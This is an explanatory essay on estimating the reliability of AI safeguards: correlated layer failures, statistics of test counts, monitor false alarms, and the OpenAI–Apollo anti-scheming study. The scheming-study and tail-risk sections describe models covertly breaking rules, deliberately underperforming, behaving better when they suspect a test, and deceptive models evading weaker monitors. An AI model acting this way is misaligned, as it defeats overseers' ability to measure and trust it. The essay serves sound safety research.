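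A program can have a low failure rate and still be useless as a backup for another program. In one pair, the program from Irvine was right on 99.9 percent of all cases but failed on all 323 cases where the program from Virginia failed. It would therefore have caught none of the Virginia program's failures.

Sometimes the students had made the same mistake. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is 180 degrees, not only if it is 0. But *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* reports that many of the joint failures came from faults that looked unrelated and were sometimes in entirely different parts of the programs. These faults still caused failures on the same inputs, as Eckhardt and Lee's model would predict.

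Combining the programs still helped. A single program failed on 0.07 percent of cases on average, while a group of three failed on 0.004 percent, a roughly 17-fold improvement. If the programs had failed independently, the improvement would have been about 600-fold.

The experiment annoyed proponents of the method, especially Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and several of his former students. They said that Knight and Leveson had used a casual programming process, small programs and too little testing, and that a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. They also cited a UCLA study of six programs in six languages, in which only one pair of the 82 faults found before acceptance was identical.

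Knight and Leveson answered that counting identical faults doesn't show how often programs fail together, and that the UCLA study had published no failure rates. They also argued that its 64-page specification fixed so much of the design that the programs had little room to differ. Their best evidence was a larger NASA study, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, led by Eckhardt with one of the critics taking part. It used 20 programs from four universities, and again the failures were not independent. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) also used a model to suggest that minor changes to the development process would do little to prevent joint failures.

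Knight and Leveson had the stronger case, although both sides' experiments relied on students and small programs. They concluded only that independence did not hold for the program they tested, and did not claim that N-version programming was useless. Their result doesn't provide a value of β that an AI developer could use, but it does mean that separate development alone is a poor reason to assume independence. Butler and Finelli go further in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, arguing that experiments can't justify the assumption at the very high reliability that life-critical software needs, and that the subjective arguments for it are too weak to justify it either.

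### Seven alignment techniques and their shared weaknesses

Cost used to be a major obstacle to N-version programming. Language models have made programs much cheaper to write, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that people have started experimenting with many versions again. But if one model writes all the versions, they may well share its misunderstandings.

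The same question arises for alignment techniques, which aim to give an AI system the goals and behaviour its developers intend. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, examined how far seven of these techniques might fail under the same conditions:

- **Human feedback:** people rate a model's answers, and training makes the highly rated kinds more likely.
- **AI feedback:** another AI gives the ratings, following written principles.
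- **Weak-to-strong training:** a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model, in the hope that the model will do better than its supervisor.
- **Debate:** two AI systems argue opposite sides, and a person picks the winner.
- **Representation engineering:** researchers find patterns of internal activity that correspond to concepts such as honesty, then strengthen or suppress them.
- **Scientist AI:** developers build a system that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own.
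- **Iterated amplification:** a person splits a hard task into easier ones for weaker AIs, and a new model learns from the combined result.

For each technique, Dung and Mai asked whether each of seven conditions would give it a non-negligible chance of failing. In the table, "yes" means the technique is vulnerable to that condition.

| Condition | Human feedback | AI feedback | Weak-to-strong | Debate | Representation engineering | Scientist AI | Amplification |
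|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers won't accept the cost in money or performance | No | No | No | Unclear | No | Yes | Yes |
| AI abilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Unclear* | No |
| Models learn early in training to fake good behaviour | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | No* |
| AI systems collude | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Unclear | No* |
| Training on a narrow bad task causes broad misbehaviour | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
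| Checking work is not much easier than doing it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Lessons from alignment training generalise dangerously | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes* | No | Yes |

An asterisk marks an answer that another passage in the paper contradicts. For example, the text says that amplification may be vulnerable to both deception and collusion.

Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training are cheap and fit easily into the way companies already train models. But they share five weaknesses, so a company that used all three would have much less protection than one might expect from three safeguards. Scientist AI and amplification avoid most of those weaknesses, but Dung and Mai doubt that private companies would pay for them.

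Dung and Mai see more promise in combining debate with representation engineering, because each covers most of the other's weaknesses. For instance, debate might expose a model that fakes good behaviour, while collusion between debaters wouldn't affect an intervention on a model's internal activity. But according to the table, both methods are vulnerable to dangerous generalisation, so they could still fail for the same reason. Nobody has yet shown that debate works in practice. They also conclude that interpretability-based methods are a valuable layer, which is consistent with Nanda's call for a portfolio of safeguards.

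All of this is Dung and Mai's judgment, which they call highly exploratory. They drew on published research but ran no experiments of their own. A shared "yes" means that two techniques could fail under the same condition, but nobody can calculate β from the table without knowing how often that condition arises and how often both techniques would then fail. The first row also describes a different kind of problem from the rest, because a technique that is too expensive to use is never in place to fail on a demand.

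The analysis also leaves out monitoring and safety evaluations, which a company would probably use as its later layers and which might fail under quite different conditions from the training methods. So the table is good evidence against assuming that training techniques fail independently, but it provides little evidence about a complete set of safeguards.

### When one language model checks another

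Developers often use one language model to grade or monitor another. If the second model makes the same mistakes as the first, it will approve many of the answers it should reject.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured this overlap across more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. If each had chosen at random among three wrong options, they would have agreed a third of the time. Models from the same company tended to make similar errors, as did larger and more accurate models from different companies.

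The 60 percent agreement rate covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it is not the chance that a checker will miss an error. Suppose the first model is wrong on 10 percent of questions, and the second is wrong on half of those. Both are then wrong on 5 percent of all questions, compared with 1 percent if each had a 10 percent error rate and their errors were independent. If they agree on 60 percent of their shared errors, they give the same wrong answer to 3 percent of all questions, and comparing their answers won't reveal these mistakes.

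Raw agreement can also mislead, because two models that are each right 95 percent of the time will both be right on about 90 percent of questions even if their errors are unrelated. Goel, Strüber and colleagues corrected for this in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) and found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable. When they used models as judges, the judges favoured models similar to themselves.

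These results come from test questions, not from attempts at sabotage, and two models that share a misconception about chemistry might still differ in how well they notice an agent deleting its logs. The models tested are also at least a year old, and if errors have continued to become more similar as models improve, the problem is worse now. A monitor from a different company is probably a better check than a copy of the model it watches, but a developer still can't multiply the two models' failure rates to get the chance that both fail.

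### What a combined claim has to report

There is a formula for combining layers that doesn't assume independence:

P(all three fail) = P(1 fails) × P(2 fails | 1 fails) × P(3 fails | 1 and 2 fail)

A company that claims 99.9 percent for a stack of safeguards therefore has to report how often each layer fails on the cases that the earlier layers missed. The table shows why the overall rates aren't enough, using 10,000 staged attacks on each of two three-layer stacks. Every layer in both stacks would stop 90 percent of the attacks on its own, but one in ten of the attacks on the second stack is hard. As in the earlier example, each layer in that stack misses 5 percent of the ordinary attacks and 55 percent of the hard ones.

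| | Independent failures | Some attacks harder than others |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that reach layer 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Layer 1 misses | 10% | 10% |
| Attacks that reach layer 2 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Layer 2 misses | 10% | 32.5% |
| Attacks that reach layer 3 | 100 | 325 |
| Layer 3 misses | 10% | 51.5% |
| Attacks that get through | 10 | about 168 |

If the company reports only that each layer stops 90 percent of attacks, nobody can tell which stack it has.

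The later rates are harder to measure because fewer attacks reach the later layers. With 1,000 staged attacks instead of 10,000, the third layer would face only about 10 in the first stack and 33 in the second. Testers can get more information from the same attacks by running every layer on every attack, even after an earlier layer has caught it, and recording which layers fail together. Knight and Leveson did this with their programs and found that one with a 99.9 percent success rate was useless as a backup for another.

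The staged attacks also have to resemble those the whole stack will face. An attack designed to beat only the filter may be easy for the monitor to catch, so testing only with such attacks will make the monitor look like a better second layer than it is. To measure how the stack performs against an informed attacker, testers need to know about all the layers and try to beat them together.

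## Evidence that could support a 99.9 percent claim

The most direct evidence that a safeguard is reliable is a long run of staged attacks in which it never failed. About 3,000 such tests can support a target of 99.9 percent per demand if the tests are independent and resemble real demands, though meeting those two conditions is harder than running that many tests. Stricter targets require so many tests that researchers have instead tried to extrapolate from rare misbehaviour or to prove mathematically that harm is unlikely.

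### Counting clean tests

Suppose a safeguard fails on each demand with the same probability p, independently of other demands. It gets through n tests without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To show that p is below 0.001, testers choose n so that a safeguard exactly at that limit would probably fail at least once. If they want a confidence level of C, its chance of a clean record must be no more than 1 − C:

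0.999ⁿ ≤ 1 − C

n ≥ ln(1 − C) ÷ ln(0.999)

Confidence of 95 percent requires 2,995 tests without a failure, and 99 percent requires 4,603.

The 95 percent confidence level describes the testing procedure, not the safeguard's reliability. If testers applied that procedure to many safeguards that only just missed the 99.9 percent target, they would wrongly approve about one in 20.

After n tests without a failure, testers can be 95 percent confident that p is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it works because ln(0.05) is close to −3. By this rule, 300 tests without a failure support a claim of 99 percent, and 30 support a claim of only 90 percent.

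A single failure raises the requirement for 95 percent confidence from 2,995 tests to about 4,740, and two failures raise it to about 6,300. Testers have to choose the number of tests in advance. If a team plans 2,995 tests but would extend them to 4,740 after one failure, its chance of approving a safeguard with a true failure rate of exactly 0.1 percent rises from 5 percent to 7.6 percent. If the team repairs the flaw that caused a failure, it has a new safeguard and should restart the count.

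The test would also often reject safeguards that meet the target. A safeguard that fails on 3 demands in 10,000, when the target allows 10, has a 41 percent chance of completing 2,995 tests without a failure. To pass nine times out of ten, it would have to fail on only about 1 demand in 28,000.

### What a clean record predicts

A Bayesian tester starts with a prior, which is a set of beliefs about p before any testing, and updates it as results come in. The uniform prior treats every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After n tests without a failure, the probability that p is below 0.001 is then

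1 − 0.999ⁿ⁺¹

This reaches 95 percent after 2,994 tests, one fewer than before.

The same prior puts the chance of failure on the next demand at 1/(n + 2), which falls to 1 in 1,000 after only 998 clean tests. A company whose target is a degree of belief about a single future demand therefore needs a third as many tests. But the chance of getting through the next m demands without a failure is

(n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

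After 998 clean tests, the safeguard has only an even chance of surviving another 999 demands.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argued in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that, without other information, a program that has run for some time without failing has about an even chance of running for as long again. A clean record alone therefore can't justify confidence about a much longer period.

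### Why very high reliability is out of reach

Each extra nine multiplies the number of tests by about ten.

| Reliability per demand | Clean tests for 95% confidence | Clean tests for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 299 | 459 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 99.99% | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 99.9999% | about 3 million | about 4.6 million |
| One failure in a billion | about 3 billion | about 4.6 billion |

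A company that expects 1,000 demands and wants a 99.9 percent chance of surviving all of them needs the reliability in the six-nines row, so it would have to run about 3 million tests.

*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) calculates that supporting an aircraft failure rate of one in a billion per hour through testing alone would take around a billion hours of operation, or about 115,000 years. With 1,000 copies running at once, it would still take more than a century. Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion in 1993.

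Testing self-driving cars poses a weaker version of the problem. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) uses the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles as its baseline. To show with 95 percent confidence that self-driving cars are no deadlier than that, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years. Estimating the death rate to within 20 percent would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet.

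A fleet of 10,000 cars could cover the 275 million miles in under seven weeks, but the company would be running its test on the public. An AI developer can stage attacks in simulation, where a failure hurts nobody. It can easily run three thousand of them, so the infeasibility results don't rule out testing a claim of 99.9 percent per demand, though they do rule out testing targets that cover a whole civilisation or a long period of heavy use.

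The unit of exposure for a pre-deployment audit is one model, so each test of the audit requires a model with a hidden danger. To support a 99.9 percent claim, a company would need 2,995 such models, different enough to count as separate cases, and its auditors would have to catch every one.

### What earlier evidence adds

Engineers need fewer tests if they already have good reasons to think that a system contains no serious faults. Suppose they are 95 percent sure of this, and think there is a 5 percent chance of a fault that causes failure on 1 demand in 100. After 300 tests without a failure, the probability that the fault exists falls to 0.26 percent. If the fault would cause failure on only 1 demand in 10,000, the same tests reduce the probability only from 5 to 4.9 percent. For very rare failures, nearly all the confidence has to come from evidence gathered before the tests.

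Bloomfield and Rushby describe a more careful method called conservative Bayesian inference. If engineers begin with 95 percent confidence that a system is free of faults, n hours without a failure can justify expecting another 10n hours without one, instead of an even chance of another n. Engineers can also build confidence in stages. An aircraft type might need to be safe for a billion hours over its life but for only 100,000 hours in its first year, when few are flying. With that starting confidence, 10,000 hours of testing would be enough for the first year. Experience from each year then supports confidence in the next.

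Bloomfield and Rushby attribute to the safety engineer Philip Koopman the objection that this approach exposes early users to more risk. They concede this, but argue that the added risk is acceptable if the initial estimate already meets the safety requirement. The approach also assumes that the future will resemble the past, which is doubtful when a developer replaces its model every few months.

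The bigger difficulty for AI is getting the initial 95 percent. Aircraft engineers get it by understanding the design in detail and checking that the software follows it. Bloomfield and Rushby think this is currently infeasible for machine learning because a trained model's inner workings are opaque. They would instead put the AI inside a system of simpler guards that engineers can analyse. Interpretability might one day supply the missing understanding, but Nanda argues that it won't do so reliably.

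### Whether the tests resemble real demands

Bloomfield and Rushby say that even a failure probability as modest as 1 in 1,000 is hard to measure. Testers must select cases at random, in the proportions in which they occur in real use. The test environment must reproduce the real one, and the person or program judging the results must recognise every failure. There must also be no important changes as the system runs, such as memory filling up or attackers learning more about it.

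If the marker overlooks one failure in five, testers need about 3,740 apparently clean results instead of 2,995. Dependence between tests can weaken the evidence much more. Suppose a company writes 30 attack scenarios and has a language model reword each one 100 times. If the safeguard always handles every version of a scenario the same way, the 3,000 tests count as only 30 independent ones. A clean record then supports only the claim that the failure probability is at most 9.5 percent.

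For a safeguard, "real use" means demands, the cases where it has to act, rather than ordinary traffic. A company can't learn whether its monitor would catch an attempt to build a weapon by testing it on a million harmless questions about recipes. But nobody has a record of real demands to sample from, so testers have to guess what they would look like. An attacker who searches for weak points will also try cases that no random sample contains.

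### The Apollo Research and OpenAI study

Another problem arises when a model knows it is being tested. The most informative study is *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025), from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. The researchers looked for signs of scheming, in which an AI secretly pursues aims that its developers didn't intend.

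The researchers couldn't observe scheming directly, so they measured "covert actions", such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. They put models in simulated tasks that created an opportunity or a reason to act covertly, and counted how often the models did. They then trained the models to reason about a written set of principles against covert action before acting. They tested the models on 26 evaluations, with more than 180 environments, that differed greatly from the training, to check that the models hadn't merely memorised the right behaviour for familiar tasks.

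| Model | Covert actions before training | Covert actions after training | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 13% | 0.4% | 97% |
| o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% | 97% |

This is a large improvement, but 0.4 percent is still four times the failure rate that a 99.9 percent target allows. At 0.4 percent, o3 would take about 12 covert actions in 2,995 tests, whereas a clean record requires none.

The comparison is even less favourable if a demand is defined as a case in which the untrained model would have acted covertly, because the training then prevented covert action in about 97 percent of demands, or 1.5 nines. This figure assumes that the trained model acted covertly in the same kinds of cases as the untrained model.

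Neither figure is a probability of catastrophe, because most covert actions would do little harm and a company would have other safeguards to back up the training. The tasks were also designed to tempt the models, so the rates are probably higher than in everyday work, but tempting situations are where a safeguard against scheming needs to work.

The models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test of their alignment. Schoen and colleagues found causal evidence that this awareness reduced covert behaviour and that its absence increased it. They therefore couldn't rule out that some of the improvement came from the models recognising the tests.

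Suppose, for example, that a trained model acts covertly in 2 percent of cases when it doesn't suspect a test, and never when it does. If it suspects a test in 80 percent of evaluations, testers will measure a rate of 0.4 percent. In real use, if it never suspects a test, the rate will be 2 percent, which is 20 times the 0.1 percent that the target allows.

A clean test record is weaker evidence if the model can tell when it is being tested. If a model passes all 2,995 tests but recognises 90 percent of them, only about 300 are evidence of how it acts when it thinks it is unobserved, which is enough to support a claim of 99 percent but not 99.9 percent. If it recognises every test, the record supports no claim about its behaviour in real use.

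Testers could discard the cases in which the model mentions a test, but a model can suspect it is being tested without writing that down. Schoen and colleagues warn that their methods depend on people being able to read the model's reasoning, and that models' reasoning may not stay readable. They also trained a hidden goal into a model to see whether the anti-scheming training would remove it. The anti-scheming training largely stopped the model from pursuing the goal, but further attempts to provoke misbehaviour still succeeded.

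Both o3 and o4-mini date from April 2025, so the rates may not apply to current models. The inference problem still applies, because a more capable model will presumably be better at telling a test from real use.

### Forecasting from the worst questions

A developer may test a model on 1,000 questions and then release it to users who ask billions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025), written mainly by Anthropic researchers, tries to predict failures after release from the results of the smaller test.

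Because a language model chooses its words partly at random, one that refuses a dangerous question a thousand times may still answer it on the next attempt. Jones and colleagues call the chance that a given question produces the unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability. Two questions that the model refused in testing may have elicitation probabilities of one in a hundred and one in a billion, a difference that doesn't show up in a count of failures.

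A forecast takes four steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each test question, either by sampling many answers or by calculating the probability that the model gives to a particular harmful answer.
2. Keep the ten questions with the highest probabilities.
3. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), and fit a straight line relating the score to the logarithm of the share of questions that score at least as high.
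4. Extend the line to the share that matters, such as one question in 100,000, and convert the score there back to a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. For many distributions, the top end has one of a few standard shapes, whatever the rest of the distribution looks like. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel shape.

With this shape, −log p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of questions grows tenfold. Suppose the worst question in 100 has an elicitation probability of 1 in a million (10⁻⁶), and the worst in 1,000 has 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). In base 10, −log p has shrunk from 6 to 4, or by a third. If it keeps shrinking by a third, the worst question in 10,000 has a probability of 10⁻²·⁶⁷, or about 0.2 percent, and the worst in 100,000 has about 1.7 percent.

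A target that covers the whole period of use applies to the chance of at least one failure across all the questions users ask. Jones and colleagues estimate this chance by sampling a failure probability for each question from the test results and the line extrapolated from them.

The researchers tested the method on Claude models from 2024, using requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 questions to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 86 percent of the time. Across all settings for this kind of forecast, the figure was 72 percent. Forecasts of the chance of at least one failure, made from 1,000 questions, were off by a factor of about 20 on average.

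These are good results for predicting events nobody has seen, and better than those of a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the questions. The forecasts are not precise enough to support a 99.9 percent claim on their own, because the true failure probability could easily be 1 percent when the forecast is 0.1 percent. A company could allow for this by requiring a forecast well below its limit. It also helps a little that the method underestimated the risk of the worst question only 34 percent of the time.

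Jones and colleagues also forecast how often a model would choose power-seeking or self-preserving options in multiple-choice questions. Their forecasts of the highest probability of such a choice were off by an average of 5 percentage points. They caution that these choices might not reflect the model's behaviour in open-ended tasks.

The forecasts extend to at most 1,000 times as many questions as the test, because checking forecasts for billions of questions would have cost too much. The test questions and the later questions also came from the same source. Jones and colleagues didn't study attackers who adapt to the model's answers, or users who start using the model for new purposes.

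### Sampling from an unsafe copy

Step 1 requires many more attempts when a harmful answer appears only once in thousands of them. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured how common such questions are by asking five small models 313 harmful questions, without any trick to get around the models' training. Llama-3.1-8B's single most likely answer was harmful for 1.6 percent of the questions. After 10,000 attempts at each question, the model had given at least one harmful answer to 74 percent. For the safest model, Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3 to 17.9 percent.

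To estimate these small probabilities with fewer attempts, Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity to make an unsafe copy, collect harmful answers from it, and then calculate how much less likely the original model was to give each one. The estimate is the average of

h(x) × p(x)/q(x)

over all the copy's answers x. Here p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities that the original and the copy give to the answer, and h(x) is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if not.

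Suppose the copy gives 250 harmful answers out of 500, and the original is 5,000 times less likely to give each of them. The original's estimated rate of harmful answers is then 250/500 × 1/5,000, or 1 in 10,000. At that rate, finding one harmful answer from the original would take 10,000 attempts on average.

In the experiments, the method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. Angell and colleagues checked the method against 10,000 ordinary samples per question, which can't confirm estimates far below 1 in 10,000. An unsafe copy may also never give a kind of harmful answer that the original would give, and a limited sample will then underestimate the risk.

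More fundamentally, each estimate applies to only one exact wording of a question. Innocent changes to that wording could shift the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so a model might meet a limit of 0.1 percent on the tested wording and exceed it on another. Angell and colleagues found that they could still predict average and worst-case risk on new questions by applying extreme value theory to their estimates, much as Jones and colleagues do.

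### Estimating a failure without finding one

Importance sampling still requires finding examples of the failure, and a deceptive model that almost always recognises tests might never produce one. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* instead proposes estimating the probability of catastrophic behaviour from the model's structure.

Suppose a model acts catastrophically only if 20 internal features are strongly active at once, and each is strongly active on 1 input in 100. If the features are independent, the probability that an input activates all of them is (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰, and we can calculate this without finding such an input. As with layers of safeguards, this estimate could be far too low if the features tend to occur together.

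The Center argues that even a poor estimate could expose a deceptive model. Such a model will occasionally mistake a test for a real situation, so its probability of acting catastrophically in a test is slightly above zero. A harmless model is very unlikely to carry out a complicated catastrophic plan by accident. Researchers could detect the difference between the two probabilities without measuring either accurately.

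Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested early versions of this idea at the Center. They used very small language models, with one, two or four layers, and tried to estimate how often random input would make a model choose a particular next token (a word or part of a word). They ran each model on 4.3 billion inputs to find the true probabilities, and selected tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times, too few to expect even one occurrence of a selected token.

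Two of the methods searched for inputs that produced the token and reweighted them by importance sampling. Another, quadratic logit decomposition, needed no such inputs. It split the model's internal activity on each random input into two parts and combined parts from different inputs. It could make 4.3 billion artificial cases from 65,536 inputs, enough to estimate a probability of one in a billion if the two parts were independent.

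Both approaches did better than ordinary sampling, and the searches tended to do best. This was disappointing for the Center's programme, which aimed to work without a search. Wu and Hilton also adjusted every method's estimates using the known true probabilities, which nobody would have for a real catastrophe.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) repeated the comparison on the same models without that adjustment. The search methods often found no examples of the rarest tokens, so their estimates were zero. An estimate of zero is the worst error for a safety claim because it looks like perfect reliability. The decomposition method avoided zeros but gave estimates that were too high, especially for the rarest tokens.

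Parulekar and Liu added a method that breaks a rare event into a series of more likely ones. If internal activity has a 1 in 10 chance of passing each of seven successive thresholds on the way to the event, given that it passed the previous one, the event has a 1 in 10 million chance of happening. The method's estimates were closer to the truth on average but more scattered, and some were far too low. Parulekar and Liu recommend choosing a method by how much harm its errors would do. A company that wants to show that a catastrophe is unlikely should prefer the method that tends to overestimate the probability.

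The Center's newer work does not use sampling. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) study simple neural networks with random weights. Their method starts with a mathematical description of the inputs, including their averages and how they vary together, and calculates how each layer changes that description. For rare events, it was far more accurate than sampling with similar computing power. That computing power allowed 5,695 sampling runs, which makes events rarer than about 1 in 6,000 hard to measure. The new method had an error below 30 percent for events 100 times rarer than that.

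But training makes a network's weights far from random, and no method of this kind yet works on a model that anyone would deploy. Wu and colleagues say their method has good guarantees only for untrained networks, and they think extending it may require information about how training shaped the weights.

Even a method that worked would leave two other gaps. Its estimate would apply only to a stated distribution of inputs, and the Alignment Research Center acknowledges that a deceptive model might wait for a particular opportunity that no tester could anticipate. Somebody also has to define catastrophe precisely enough for a computer to detect it. The Center proposes that a weaker, trusted AI inspect each action, with extra time and the chance to question the stronger model. If the weaker AI cannot recognise some catastrophic actions and the stronger model knows which ones, the estimated probability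 could be close to zero even for a model that intends to take them.

### A mathematical bound on harm

A proof could in principle cover situations that nobody has tested. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues have worked on a guardrail that would calculate an upper bound on the probability of harm before each action and block the action if the bound was too high. Bengio's *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* explains that the guardrail would consider many hypotheses about how the world works, because several may fit the data and nobody knows which is right.

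It would then look for a hypothesis that is both plausible and pessimistic. In a simplified version, it multiplies the weight of each hypothesis by the harm that the hypothesis predicts, and picks the one with the highest product. The numbers here are invented:

| Hypothesis about an action | Weight, given the data | Predicted chance of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost harmless | 90% | 0.01% | 0.009% |
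| Slightly dangerous | 9% | 1% | 0.09% |
| Very dangerous | 1% | 50% | 0.5% |

The guardrail uses the third hypothesis, so its bound is 50 percent, although the average chance of harm is only about 0.6 percent. It blocks the action because the bound is above the 0.1 percent limit. As data accumulate, false hypotheses lose weight and the bound should get closer to the true chance of harm.

The bound holds only if the guardrail's hypotheses include the true one and it starts with more than a negligible weight. This is what Bengio means by a sufficiently broad prior. If the real danger works in a way that no hypothesis describes, more data won't correct the error. The guardrail also needs accurate weights, which take a great deal of computation, and a definition of harm that covers what people care about.

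Bengio and his colleagues proved one result for independent examples from an unchanging source and another for the more realistic case in which conditions change. Their simulations agreed with the theory, but they used toy settings where a computer could calculate every weight exactly. For a real system, a neural network would have to approximate the weights, and the supervised AI might learn to exploit the network's mistakes. Bengio lists this among the open problems, along with excessive caution. An overly cautious guardrail could meet a 99.9 percent target by blocking nearly everything, which would make it useless.

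More computing power should make the approach's estimates more accurate, so safety could improve as AI advances instead of falling behind.

*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) sets out a more ambitious programme at the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). David Dalrymple, the programme's director at the time, objects that tests examine a finite list of questions, while users can combine a model with other software in far more ways than anyone can list. He would prefer a guarantee that covers an infinite family of plausible starting conditions.

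In the plan, advanced AI first helps human experts write a mathematical model of the part of the world where a system will operate, and a precise definition of safety. AI then searches for a proof that, in this model, the system will keep the probability of harm below a stated limit. A separate, mathematically verified program checks the proof. Together, these parts form a "gatekeeper" that lets the system act only within the limits covered by the proof.

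An untrusted AI can search for the proof, because a false proof would fail the check. The guarantee then depends on the world model, which must include every route by which the system could cause serious harm and whose assumptions must cover the conditions that actually arise. Teams of people would audit the model, since no proof inside it can show that it matches the world.

Dalrymple proposes demonstrations such as balancing an electricity grid, managing supply chains and optimising clinical trials. These tasks are narrow enough that experts have a fair chance of listing the important causes of failure. The plan's longer-term aim is to defend humanity against rogue AI, with a milestone less than 15 years away. Bloomfield and Rushby call proposals for "guaranteed safe" AI speculative.

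The world model for a grid controller might cover demand, weather and broken cables. A proof could then show that the controller has at most a 0.1 percent chance a year of causing a major blackout. The model for a superintelligence that talks to people would also have to cover everything the superintelligence might persuade them to do.

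## From a measured detection rate to the chance of stopping a catastrophe

A monitor that detects 99.9 percent of attacks in a test doesn't have a 99.9 percent chance of stopping a catastrophe, even if the test matches real use perfectly. The alarm has to come early enough, a person or a program has to act on it, and the action has to work:

P(stopped | demand) = P(detected in time) × P(acted on | detected in time) × P(action sufficient | acted on)

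Suppose a monitor detects 99.9 percent of attacks in time, reviewers act on 95 percent of the true alarms, and their action stops the attack 99 percent of the time. The chance of stopping the catastrophe is then

0.999 × 0.95 × 0.99 ≈ 0.94

About 6 percent of demands end in catastrophe, 60 times as many as the target allows. A perfect monitor would barely help, because the other two steps limit the overall chance of stopping a catastrophe to 94.05 percent. To meet the target with three equally reliable steps, each could fail only about once in 3,000 demands.

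Any of the steps can fail while the others work. A program that checks an agent's log overnight may detect a theft hours after the agent has sent the data away. Banning an attacker's account achieves little if the attacker has another one. Even automatic action can fail. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of Anthropic's filters in which a programming error let people keep receiving part of an answer after a filter had flagged it.

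### False alarms

A monitor's detection rate, or true-positive rate, is the share of harmful actions it flags. Its false-positive rate is the share of harmless actions it flags. A monitor could reach a detection rate of 100 percent by flagging everything, so neither rate means much without the other.

Suppose a monitor catches 99.9 percent of harmful actions and wrongly flags only 0.1 percent of harmless ones. An AI agent takes a million actions, of which one is harmful. The monitor will almost certainly flag the harmful action, but it will also flag about 1,000 harmless ones:

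999,999 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

About 1 in 1,000 of these alarms comes from a real attack. This is the base-rate problem. When harmful actions are rare enough, even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms. Reviewing all the alarms would take about 167 hours at ten minutes each. People who have dismissed hundreds of false alarms may well dismiss the real one too, so the 95 percent in the earlier example could be too high.

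Most monitors give each action a score, and the developer chooses the threshold above which a score raises an alarm. A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but fewer detections. The table shows this trade-off for the same monitor, assuming the scores of harmless and harmful actions follow two bell curves of equal width.

| False-positive rate | False alarms per million actions | Detection rate |
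|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 99.3% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 97.2% |
| 1 in a million | 1 | 92.3% |

A company that can review only ten alarms per million actions has to accept a detection rate of 97.2 percent. It then misses 28 times as many attacks as the target allows, even if the reviewers make no mistakes.

Anthropic ran into this problem with its filters, AI models trained to recognise questions and answers about weapons. The prototype that Sharma and colleagues gave to outside testers would have refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, the company's chat service, which is too much for a commercial product. A later version, which covered only chemical weapons, raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points.

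The threshold explains only part of the difference, because the later version also had better training data, which can improve both rates at once. When Sharma and colleagues ran improved filters on a sample of the testers' earlier attacks, fewer got through than with the prototype, while refusals came to about 1.74 percent of traffic. But the testers had designed those attacks against the prototype, so the comparison favours the improved filters.

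Another way to ease the trade-off is to use a monitor that needs little compute to select exchanges for a better monitor to check. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's newer system, which works this way. A probe that reads the model's internal activity checks every exchange and passes about 5.5 percent to a larger filter. In a month-long trial, the system refused 0.05 percent of real traffic. Out of a million exchanges, the larger filter would check 55,000 and the system would refuse 500. The probe's threshold can be low because a false alarm at that stage only uses some extra computing time. But people who are refused don't get an answer, and if weapon-builders are rare, most of the 500 refused questions would be harmless.

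### What published tests have measured

A score on a safeguard test is a fraction, so its meaning depends on the denominator. Anthropic's filters have undergone some of the largest tests, which used several different denominators.

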